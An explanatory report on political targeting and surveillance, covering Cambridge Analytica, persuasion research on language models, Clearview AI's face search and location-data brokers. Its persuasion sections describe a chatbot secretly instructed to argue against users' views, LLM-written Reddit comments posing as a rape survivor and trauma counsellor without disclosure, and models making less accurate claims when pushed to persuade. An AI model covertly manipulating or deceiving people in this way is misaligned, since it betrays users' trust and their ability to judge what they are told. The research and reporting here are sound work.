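The Cambridge psychologists measured accuracy as the correlation, r, between the predicted trait and the person's own questionnaire answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In a 2015 paper, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported an average of about 0.56 for their model, compared with 0.58 for a spouse. With only ten likes, the model did about as well as a work colleague, at roughly 0.27. Kogan generally treated ten likes as enough for a confident score.

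If both the prediction and the true trait follow a bell curve, the chance that the model puts someone on the correct side of the average is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

That gives 69 percent for r = 0.56 and 59 percent for r = 0.27, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A campaign that sent one advert to extraverts and another to introverts would have sent the wrong one to about four in ten people with ten likes.

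Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 31 servers and 700 terabytes of material. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that Cambridge Analytica's models had some success on people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate on anyone new. Most of the company's tools were standard software that anyone could download, and some of its staff worried about what its leaders were saying in public.

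Cambridge Analytica advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The largest files the regulator listed had about 500 data points on each of 160 million people and 3,000 on each of 100 million. They came from data brokers and political data companies, which would also sell to other campaigns. The personality file had ten data points on each of 30 million people.

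Clients bought a list of voters sorted by software, which scored people for party leaning, voting frequency and personality, and grouped similar people so that a campaign could aim adverts at them. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data had informed advertising in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish which data any campaign had used.

The regulator also found that the company had done almost nothing in Britain's EU referendum, and many newspapers led with that. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the regulator's letter was limited in scope and that informed critics had never made the allegation it dismissed. The objection seems fair, because weak models don't excuse how the company got its data.

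### Fines and a deletion order

After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the data be deleted. Kogan and SCL certified that they had deleted it, but copies survived, some of them in personal Gmail accounts. The affair became a scandal only in March 2018, when a former employee, Christopher Wylie, went to the press. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy that May.

Facebook paid by far the most. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty, equal to about 26 days of the company's revenue that year. The agency could demand so much because Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old British law allowed. SCL Elections, the group's British election business, had to pay £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice. The chief executive, Alexander Nix, received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director.

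Nix and Kogan also settled with the FTC, which required them to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Including the algorithms was sensible because a trained model is still useful after the data is deleted. Cambridge Analytica had already stopped operating when the FTC issued its order against the company.

Facebook ended this way of collecting data when it stopped giving apps access to friends' profiles. The change took full effect in 2015, before any of the penalties.

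### Psy-Group and its invented people

Psy-Group, the Israeli firm that took part in the Catalyst affair alongside Black Cube, sold covert influence campaigns. Its staff ran "avatars", fake people with social media accounts and plausible histories. In 2016 it offered Donald Trump's campaign a plan to win over about 5,000 Republican convention delegates, partly by using avatars, for more than $3 million. There is no sign that the campaign accepted. The following year a client reportedly paid about $230,000 for a covert campaign to influence a vote on a hospital's board in Tulare, California, but the client's side lost. The firm closed in 2018.

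One lost vote in a small city proves little about the method, but it gives an idea of what covert influence cost when people had to write every post.

### Do matched messages work?

The best-known evidence for personality targeting comes from three Facebook campaigns, reported by Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell in 2017, that together reached about 3.5 million people. The researchers aimed adverts at people who had liked pages typical of a trait, as any advertiser could at the time, and did not score anyone individually.

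In the first campaign, a beauty retailer's adverts came in a lively version for extraverts and a quiet one for introverts. People who saw the version that matched their personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as those who saw the mismatched one. In the other two campaigns, for a crossword app and a simple puzzle game, tailored adverts raised clicks by 30 to 40 percent and installations by 20 to 30 percent.

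These are large relative effects on very small numbers. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases. Matching raised sales from roughly 10 buyers per 100,000 people to roughly 15. That increase might be worthwhile for a shop, but it is weak evidence on whether an advert can change someone's vote.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson pointed out a more basic problem in 2018. An advertiser on Facebook chooses the audience and the advert, but Facebook's software selects which people in that audience see it, favouring those predicted to respond. The people who saw the lively advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one in ways unrelated to the match. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but the data can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't assign the adverts at random.

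Experiments that assign messages at random have given mixed results. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, cite four studies in which ChatGPT's messages worked better when they fitted the reader's psychological profile. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field that first appeared in 2024, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine personal attributes, and on average the tailored messages did no better than one good generic message.

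In their first experiment, with 400 people, Meguellati and colleagues had a model write adverts for people high in openness or neuroticism. Readers preferred these to human-written adverts 51.1 percent of the time, which is a tie. In a second experiment, with 800 people, the model used untailored appeals, such as expert authority, and readers preferred its adverts 59.1 percent of the time. The two experiments used different adverts, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the value of tailoring.

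*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested what happens when a profile is wrong. Participants divided a ten-cent bonus among charities after reading appeals tailored to their own age, sex, politics and religiosity, appeals tailored to someone else, or generic appeals. Tailoring helped in one of the two experiments, and mismatched appeals did worse in the other. For a company whose scores were wrong four times in ten, losses from mismatched appeals would have offset some of the gains from matched ones.

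### When the message can answer back

Cambridge Analytica could only send adverts. A language model can hold a conversation, and this has mattered far more than tailoring.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them to agree with it, and rated the statement again. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

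The researchers also tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations labelled with demographic and political details, or used such details to choose among its possible replies. These methods added 0.43 of a point on average, and none added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect.

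Two other changes had much larger effects than tailoring arguments to the person. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and extra training for persuasion raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 of a point, so tailoring added roughly as much as one or two more facts. The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade. When GPT-4o was told to use evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

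Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find the opposite. They put 900 people into ten-minute online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Half the opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than in an ordinary human debate, so GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the cases that were not ties. Without the information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. Human debaters were no more persuasive with the same data.

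The press reported this as proof that AI could exploit personal information. That conclusion depended on the gap between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected gap is 48.7 percent, with a range from −2.9 to 127.6 percent, so chance could explain it.

The two studies may therefore not conflict, since a range that wide is compatible with the small effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The setting could also have made a real difference, because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing the argument that suits the listener might matter more in so short a reply than when a model can give 20 facts. No experiment has tested this properly.

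Later work supports the emphasis on volume. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000, but the models shifted people's views 4.6 points further. The models averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half per reply. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

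### Getting people to listen

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for twelve weeks. For the last eight weeks, some of the voters had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

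The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. Eight weeks with the chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the question, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. Users of the secretly biased version were somewhat more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less keen to go on using it.

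The result is reassuring about AI companies that might want to bias their assistants. It applies less to a private intelligence firm, which can pick people who already care about an issue and raise it with them where they talk about it.

Persuading people to act also differs from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and arguing from facts worked worst of the eight the researchers compared. The gains came mainly from people who were already sympathetic.

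### Bots on Reddit

In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to an experiment. Over about four months, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed use of AI.

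Some of the accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For one group of posts, a second model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history, and the reply drew on that profile. According to the researchers' draft paper, these replies earned deltas about 18 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for replies written without a profile and about 3 percent for human commenters.

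The comparison with humans is rough, because human commenters had no researchers choosing their posts and presumably made up fewer life stories. The comparison between the first two groups is more useful. As in the survey experiments, the profile added almost nothing.

The moderators, who learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them afterwards, made it public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics committee had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university warned the lead researcher and promised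 stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

The academics who faced consequences had identified themselves. A firm like Psy-Group would not have written to the moderators, and there is no reason to think the moderators would have noticed on their own.

### What a profile adds

When a model is already talking with someone, a profile of that person makes its arguments only slightly more persuasive. A client who wanted to change opinions would do better to pay for a more persuasive model.

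A profile is probably more useful before the conversation starts. It can show which people already agree and need only a push to act, and the petition experiments suggest that a chatbot moves these people most easily. It can also show how to approach someone. Black Cube got McGowan to meet by inviting her to speak about women in the workplace, an offer she would take seriously. The experiments all paid people to talk, so they don't measure how much a profile helps to get a conversation started.

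Familiarity may also help. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which personalisation made users more likely to see a chatbot as a friend than as a tool, but did not make it more enjoyable to use. People confide more easily in friends, which may matter more to an investigator than to a campaign.

Warnings offer some protection if they are specific enough. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two notices on 1,500 people in Britain. A label modelled on the EU's design for marking AI-generated content did not meaningfully change how much a chatbot shifted their views. A notice that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, did reduce its effect. A law-abiding company could easily show such a notice, but a firm hired to work under a false name would lose the job if it did.

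## Clearview AI: face search and the limits of fines

Facebook ended Cambridge Analytica's way of collecting data by closing friends' profiles to apps. Clearview AI, a surveillance vendor in New York, copies photographs of faces from across the public web, so no single website can cut it off. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, each with a link to the page it came from. Judge Hamilton, writing for a US federal appeals court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), noted that the results can reveal a person's name, relationships, and political and religious affiliations.

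Clearview became widely known in January 2020, when the New York Times published an exposé about it. Its early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. The plaintiffs later sued one customer, the department store Macy's, and also alleged that Clearview had given access to political allies, including members of Congress.

### How face search works

Clearview's crawlers, programs that move from page to page, find and save images of human faces on the public internet, according to the British tribunal ruling *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). A neural network then turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the geometry of the features. Engineers train such networks on many pictures of each person, until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of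 different people do not.

A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying a and b number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of vector a. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a shop camera's picture of a thief becomes (0.6, 0.8), and two stored photos have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the first photo scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.6. The software returns the photos with the highest scores, or every photo that scores above a chosen threshold.

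Clearview's lawyers, Tor Ekeland Law (2020), told Congress that the company did not intentionally collect names or addresses and that its app did not match names to photos. That was true only in a narrow sense, since the page where a photo appears often names the person. The lawyers also said about 10 percent of the photos carried data showing where they were taken.

### Why a bigger database gives more false matches

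According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, Clearview advertises more than 70 billion images, or over eight for every person alive. IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022) reported that it had 20 billion in March 2022.

Let f be the chance that a photo of someone else scores above the threshold, and let N be the number of photos. A search then produces N × f false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is

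1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

Suppose f, the chance of a false match with any one photo, is one in ten billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 20 billion photos, a search gives two false matches on average and has an 86 percent chance of giving at least one. With 70 billion, the average is seven and at least one false match is almost certain. Clearview could bring the average back to two by raising the match threshold, but it would then miss more photos of the person being searched for, especially old or blurred ones.

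The formula treats every photo as an independent risk, but false matches come in clusters. If a man in Ohio looks like the thief, a search may return all of his photos, with the same name on every page, which an officer could easily mistake for confirmation. If the thief has no photos online, every match is false.

The value of f also varies between groups. In a letter to Clearview, Senator Edward Markey (2023) cited research that found higher rates of false matches for women and people of colour. He counted at least six false arrests in the United States after wrong face matches, though not all necessarily involved Clearview, and thought the true number was surely higher.

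### Fines that nobody could collect

The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, applies to companies based elsewhere if they monitor the behaviour of people in Europe. Regulators in Italy, France, Greece, the Netherlands and Britain fined Clearview on that basis, for a total of about €100 million, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Clearview was worth $225 million in January 2024 by one estimate, so paying the fines would have hurt the company.

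Clearview seems to have paid little or none of its European fines. The Austrian privacy group noyb says they are unpaid, as Foo and Marchandon reported for Reuters, while Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* mentions "limited cases" of compliance or payment without identifying them. France fined the company in October 2022 and had found it in breach of the order by May 2023, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023). Italy's regulator was still hoping to collect its fine in April 2025, as Biometric Update reported. The fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the EU and American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

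The fines did not stop European sales either, because Clearview apparently had none. In May 2021, before the largest fines, Clearview said that it had never had a contract with an EU customer and was not available to any, according to Meyer (2021). Swedish police had used the app, and a free trial would explain how they did so without a contract. Sweden's regulator fined the police more than $300,000. Unlike Clearview, a police force has a local budget and can't easily ignore its own country's regulator.

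In October 2025 noyb tried a different approach and filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some GDPR violations are crimes. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that executives could face personal liability and possibly jail. Prosecutors may decline to bring charges. But a conviction, unlike a fine against the company, would affect an executive personally on any trip to Europe.

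### The British case

Clearview has fought its British penalty in court. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 but let Clearview appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

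The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three questions for the judges: whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether, if not, its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether that work falls outside British law because the customers are foreign states. If the judges find that Clearview itself does the monitoring, the appeal fails on that point alone.

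On the third issue, the campaign group Privacy International argues that only states can claim a state's immunity. That seems right, since Clearview chooses which photographs to copy, and it started copying them before any particular police force asked for a search. The objection is that a regulator who controls a contractor also gets some control over the foreign police who depend on it.

If the regulator wins, the first tribunal must still decide whether the penalty was justified. More than four years after the fine, no court has made a final decision on that. Clearview's effort suggests it takes the British order seriously, and it may be more worried about deleting the data than about the £7.5 million fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that having to delete the data could end its business. A photograph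 does not show where its subject lives, so Clearview might have to delete many other people's pictures to be sure of removing those of UK residents.

### The EU ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. A scraper can argue under the GDPR that it has a legitimate interest in the pictures, but that argument is no defence against the AI Act's ban. The ban applies to the developer of such a system and to anyone who sells or uses it in the EU.

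The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. Clearview probably counts as small or medium-sized. A company with a turnover of €40 million would face a fine of at most €2.8 million, far less than the €20 million that Italy imposed under the older law, and the fine would be no easier to collect.

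The ban probably matters most for companies with operations in Europe that might otherwise build a rival to Clearview, such as a Berlin start-up or an American company with a Dublin office. The wording is less clear about customers, because a police force that only searches an existing database is not obviously creating or expanding one. The Swedish case shows, however, that older law can already apply to such a force.

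### What Illinois stopped

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act covers the collection, possession, disclosure and sale of fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans, and generally requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting them. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and a court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one award. A federal appeals court applied that limit to pending cases in April 2026, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

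Even one award per person could have ruined Clearview. If its database included six million people from Illinois, about half the state, the minimum total would have been $6 billion, roughly 27 times what the company was worth. An American court could also have enforced the awards.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued under this law and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law. That exception is of little use for the scraped database, because Clearview cannot get written consent from the millions of strangers whose pictures it copied. The settlement also required a way for Illinois residents to opt out. Hamilton writes that Clearview has sold only to government agencies and their contractors since the settlement "at the latest", so it may have dropped private customers earlier,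 but the injunction prevents it from taking them back.

New privacy laws in other American states, such as California and Virginia, also led Clearview to extend its opt-out or stop doing business there. Opting out is a weak protection, because people must first know that the company exists. Still, Clearview changed its conduct in response to these laws while it was ignoring Italian and French regulators.

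The injunction binds only Clearview, so a private intelligence firm that Clearview must turn away can still try a rival such as PimEyes, a face search service open to the public. PimEyes presents itself as a way for people to monitor their own pictures online, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that stalkers had used it and that its results sometimes showed the wrong person.

### Victims as shareholders

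The class action that followed the exposé sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 the two sides agreed to an unusual settlement. If Clearview went public or was sold, the class would get the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the January 2024 valuation. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or, by September 2027, demand 17 percent of revenue since the settlement's approval.

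The deal's $52 million would have averaged about 52 cents each for 100 million Americans. Class members from Illinois would have received ten shares each, those from California, New York or Virginia five, and those from anywhere else one. None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four new ones. Twenty-three state attorneys general also opposed the agreement, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*.

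A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court threw out the approval on procedural grounds on 13 July 2026. Everyone who negotiated for the class belonged to one of the favoured states, so nobody represented only the people who would get a single share. Two objectors also complained that the deal put no new limits on Clearview and tied the victims' payment to the company's growth. The court considered neither point disqualifying, because Clearview was unlikely to give up its business in a settlement and a trial might have bankrupted it before it paid anyone.

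The parties must now negotiate again. Some objectors may have wanted the company to go bankrupt, but bankruptcy would not necessarily have destroyed the database. A buyer could have acquired the photographs with the company's other assets.

### Government customers

Clearview's government business has grown during these cases. In September 2025 it signed a $9.2 million contract with the US immigration agency ICE, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview developing spoof detection for AI-generated, manipulated faces*. That is nearly as much as the British fine. US Customs and Border Protection signed a $225,000 contract in February 2026, under which its intelligence analysts are expected to use face search in their daily work, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*.

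The district judge in the class action acknowledged that the database had helped to solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused. Court records disclosed in August 2026 show that federal investigators also used it to surveil protesters. In late 2025 police in Dallas were considering face searches for offences as minor as trespassing and package theft.

### InquiryIQ

A face match used to give the investigator a list of web pages to read. In September 2026 WIRED reported that Clearview was testing InquiryIQ, an AI agent that does the reading. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, Lacsina's summary of WIRED's findings, says the prototype starts from a possible match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. It can use names, locations and demographic details to connect separate pieces of information, and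 it organises the results for the investigator. This amounts to profiling with some relationship mapping, and the investigator does not need to know the person's name at the start.

Clearview calls the tool an "analyst assistant" that saves investigators repetitive work. It told WIRED that it had not released InquiryIQ to police and that a human would have to verify what the tool found. It also argues that automated searches could leave a clearer record of how an investigator learned something. That could be an improvement, since many investigators presumably keep poor notes of their web searches.

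Privacy experts answer that the loss of practical obscurity could greatly expand surveillance. They also worry that a dossier that mixed up two people would look as convincing as a correct one. James Baker (2026) of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, added that the tool makes face data much more valuable and that having no online profile could start to look suspicious.

Human checking helps less than it seems to when the first step is wrong. Suppose the face search picks the man in Ohio instead of the thief. The agent then finds his employer, his address and his brother, and an officer who checks each fact against its source will find them all correct. The officer can catch the error only by going back to the photograph and checking whether it shows the same man. Police officers were involved in all the false arrests that Markey counted and did not prevent them.

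A record of the search would help an innocent suspect only if the defence could see it. In July 2026 a judge had to order disclosure of Clearview's role in an arrest in Washington, DC. The border agency's contract requires nondisclosure agreements.

Clearview had previously spent nearly $1 million trying to buy 690 million arrest records and 390 million arrest photos, with details such as Social Security numbers and email addresses, according to court records cited in 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*. An agent that can search the web for each person on demand reduces the need to buy such a collection. It also makes the method easier to copy, and the Illinois injunction would not stop another company from connecting an agent to a face search like PimEyes.

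## Location-data brokers and California's deletion platform

Location-data brokers sell records of where a phone has been, sometimes accurate to within a few metres. Unlike Clearview's photographs, which were on public web pages, these records were never published. A private intelligence firm can use such a record instead of a surveillance team. Following one person for a week would cost $42,000 at the rate Bankston and Soltani gave for five FBI agents on foot.

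### How a phone's location reaches a buyer

Most phones have a mobile advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device without knowing its owner's name. Some apps contain a component written by another company, which sends that company the ID and the phone's position whenever the user has let the app see its location. Advertising auctions also expose phones' positions. When an app has space for an advert, it sends an ad exchange a description of the phone, which may include the ID and coordinates. The exchange forwards this to many companies so that they can bid, which means the losing bidders also receive it. In December 2024 the FTC accused a broker called Mobilewalla of keeping such data even from auctions it had lost.

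California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, gives an invented but realistic example in its 2026 advisory for data brokers, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information*. A broker collects people's locations through a component in various apps and matches them to shops and organisations within 500 feet. Those shops then buy the names and contact details of people who have been nearby. A start-up building a chatbot also buys data from the broker.

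### From a nameless trail to a name

Location data can identify a phone's owner, although brokers have often defended the trade by pointing out that an advertising ID is not a name. The place where a phone spends most nights is usually its owner's home, and the place where it spends most weekdays is usually a workplace. The Record's *FTC bans data broker Kochava from selling sensitive location info* reports that one broker's data was accurate to within 10 metres, which narrows a location to about 314 square metres, roughly a house and its garden. Property records or a people-search site can supply the names of the people who live there, and the workplace shows which of them owns the phone.

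Even blurred location data can narrow a phone's owner to a few people. Under the FTC's latest order, a location no longer counts as precise if it covers a circle with a radius of at least 1,850 feet, which is about one square kilometre. Suppose 2,000 people live in the square kilometre where a phone is at night. If one in 500 of them works in the square kilometre where it is on weekdays, only four people could be its owner.

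Knowing roughly where someone lives and works can be enough to single them out. *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (Golle and Partridge, 2009) measured this using data on where Americans live and work. When both places were known to the census block, often a single city block, the typical worker was the only person with that combination. When they were known only to the census tract, an area of about 4,000 residents, the typical worker shared theirs with 20 others.

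Some brokers link location data to named people so that their customers don't have to. The FTC alleged that Kochava, a broker in Idaho, connected precise locations with names, home addresses, emails and phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026).

### Three federal orders and a theft

X-Mode, a location-data broker whose code had been in a popular Muslim prayer app, sold location data to contractors working for the US military. In January 2024 it became the first broker the FTC barred from selling data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and churches.

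Gravy Analytics agreed to a similar order in December 2024. It had drawn virtual boundaries around places and events and listed the phones inside them. Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, an essay by three former federal officials, cites examples from the FTC's complaint, including people who attended breast-cancer events and Christian churches in Minnesota. Gravy could also sort people into groups such as "parents with young kids" and "likely Republican voter".

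A month after the FTC announced that settlement, someone used a stolen access key to copy data from Gravy's cloud storage and posted a sample online. It contained tens of millions of location points, some of them from the White House, the Kremlin and military bases. Baptiste Robert, a French security researcher, used the sample to follow one phone from New York to a home in Tennessee. A ban on sales could not have prevented the theft, and the only sure protection is for the broker to hold less data.

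Kochava fought the FTC in court before settling. The FTC sued in August 2022, and a judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The judge let the case proceed in February 2024, after the FTC added detail. He held that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury under the FTC Act and that the agency only had to show that harm was likely. Kochava objected that none of the FTC's examples of harm involved its own data, but the judge ruled that harm from the sale of similar data was good evidence of the risk. That ruling probably matters more than the settlement, because it lets the FTC act before anyone can trace a stalker's purchase to a particular broker.

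The FTC and Kochava settled in May 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which lasts ten years, bans Kochava and its subsidiary from selling location data tied to medical facilities, religious organisations, schools, shelters, and military or federal law-enforcement sites. The only exception is for a service that a person has requested and clearly consented to. The subsidiary, which now runs the broker business, must also confirm that people consented to the collection of any location data it gets from suppliers, and stop using data for which it can't confirm consent. It must either tell people which buyers received their location data or give them a way to send deletion requests to those buyers.

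Notice & Comment criticises the Kochava order as weaker than X-Mode's. Its list of sensitive places omits prisons, union offices, and groups that serve people of a particular ethnic origin. (The essay says schools were dropped too, but the order still covers them.) X-Mode also could not use data about sensitive places in its products, whereas Kochava is only barred from passing it on. Kochava's subsidiary must publish a deletion timetable but can largely choose how long it keeps the data, while X-Mode could not keep data indefinitely.

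The more serious weakness of all these orders is that they protect a list of places, when the danger lies in the whole record of a person's movements. In the essay's example, a stalker can work out a woman's daily routine from a week of visits to coffee shops without ever learning that she went to a shelter. The consent check could help more, because it applies to every location. But many people have tapped "allow" on a weather app, and a supplier may present that as consent.

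The Record notes that Kochava paid no fine and that the order changes little in practice, since the company had already agreed, in a class-action settlement the previous November, to stop selling sensitive location data. As in the ChoicePoint case, the FTC generally could not fine a company for a first offence under the FTC Act.

### Government and foreign buyers

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not stop them from buying similar data. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold to several of them, including the border and immigration agencies. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules when using such data, and that one employee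 had used it to track co-workers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban such purchases without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it.

The FTC has not restricted the sale of location data to government agencies. Its order against Gravy has exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Its order against Kochava excludes data that federal agencies use for national security from the definition of "precise location data", so the order can cover a record or not depending on who is using it.

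The rules on foreign buyers are stricter. A 2024 law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, bars brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data, including precise location, to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 prohibits selling bulk location data, defined as data from more than 1,000 devices within a year, to those four countries, Cuba or Venezuela. A broker that sells such data to any other foreign buyer must forbid resale to the six countries by contract. Violating the rule can lead to prison.

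But this works only if brokers know who their customers are, and an impostor can easily open an account, as happened at ChoicePoint. California also asks brokers whether they have shared data with any of the four countries in the 2024 law. A broker that answers yes may be admitting to a federal violation, so more brokers have probably shared data than the registry lists.

In December 2024, the CFPB proposed a rule to regulate data brokers under credit-reporting law. The rule would have treated any company selling data on people's income, credit history or debts as a consumer reporting agency, regardless of how the buyer planned to use the data. It would also have restricted sales of the names and addresses that credit bureaus hold, which make it easy to find out who lives at a given address. The bureau dropped the proposal in May 2025, saying such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at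 that time.

### One request to every registered broker

California's Delete Act of 2023 focuses on the people whose data brokers hold. Until recently, anyone who wanted brokers to delete their data had to ask each one. Jackson notes in *California's Privacy Delete Button* (2026) that reporters had found 35 brokers whose deletion pages were coded to stay out of Google's results. At ten minutes a request, writing to 650 brokers would take 108 hours, and the data could return whenever a broker bought a new batch.

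The Act requires brokers to register with CalPrivacy by 31 January each year and pay a fee of about $6,000. It also created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026 and sends one free request to every registered broker. The process has four steps:

1. A resident proves that they live in California and enters details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
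2. DROP converts each detail into a scrambled code, a process called hashing. The same input always produces the same code.
3. Each broker converts its own records in the same way and compares the codes, so it learns who made a request only if it already has that person's details.
4. The broker deletes the matching records, unless the law exempts them, and reports the result.

Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to act on deletion requests made through the platform, which they must check at least every 45 days. Repeated checks catch records that a broker has bought again since the previous check.

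According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), more than 550,000 Californians had signed up by the beginning of October, and their requests went to over 650 brokers. Of those who signed up, 99 percent had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 percent by 100 or more. These rates are high for a system that had been deleting data for only two months, but they come from the brokers' own reports, and the people who signed up are only about 1.4 percent of the state's population.

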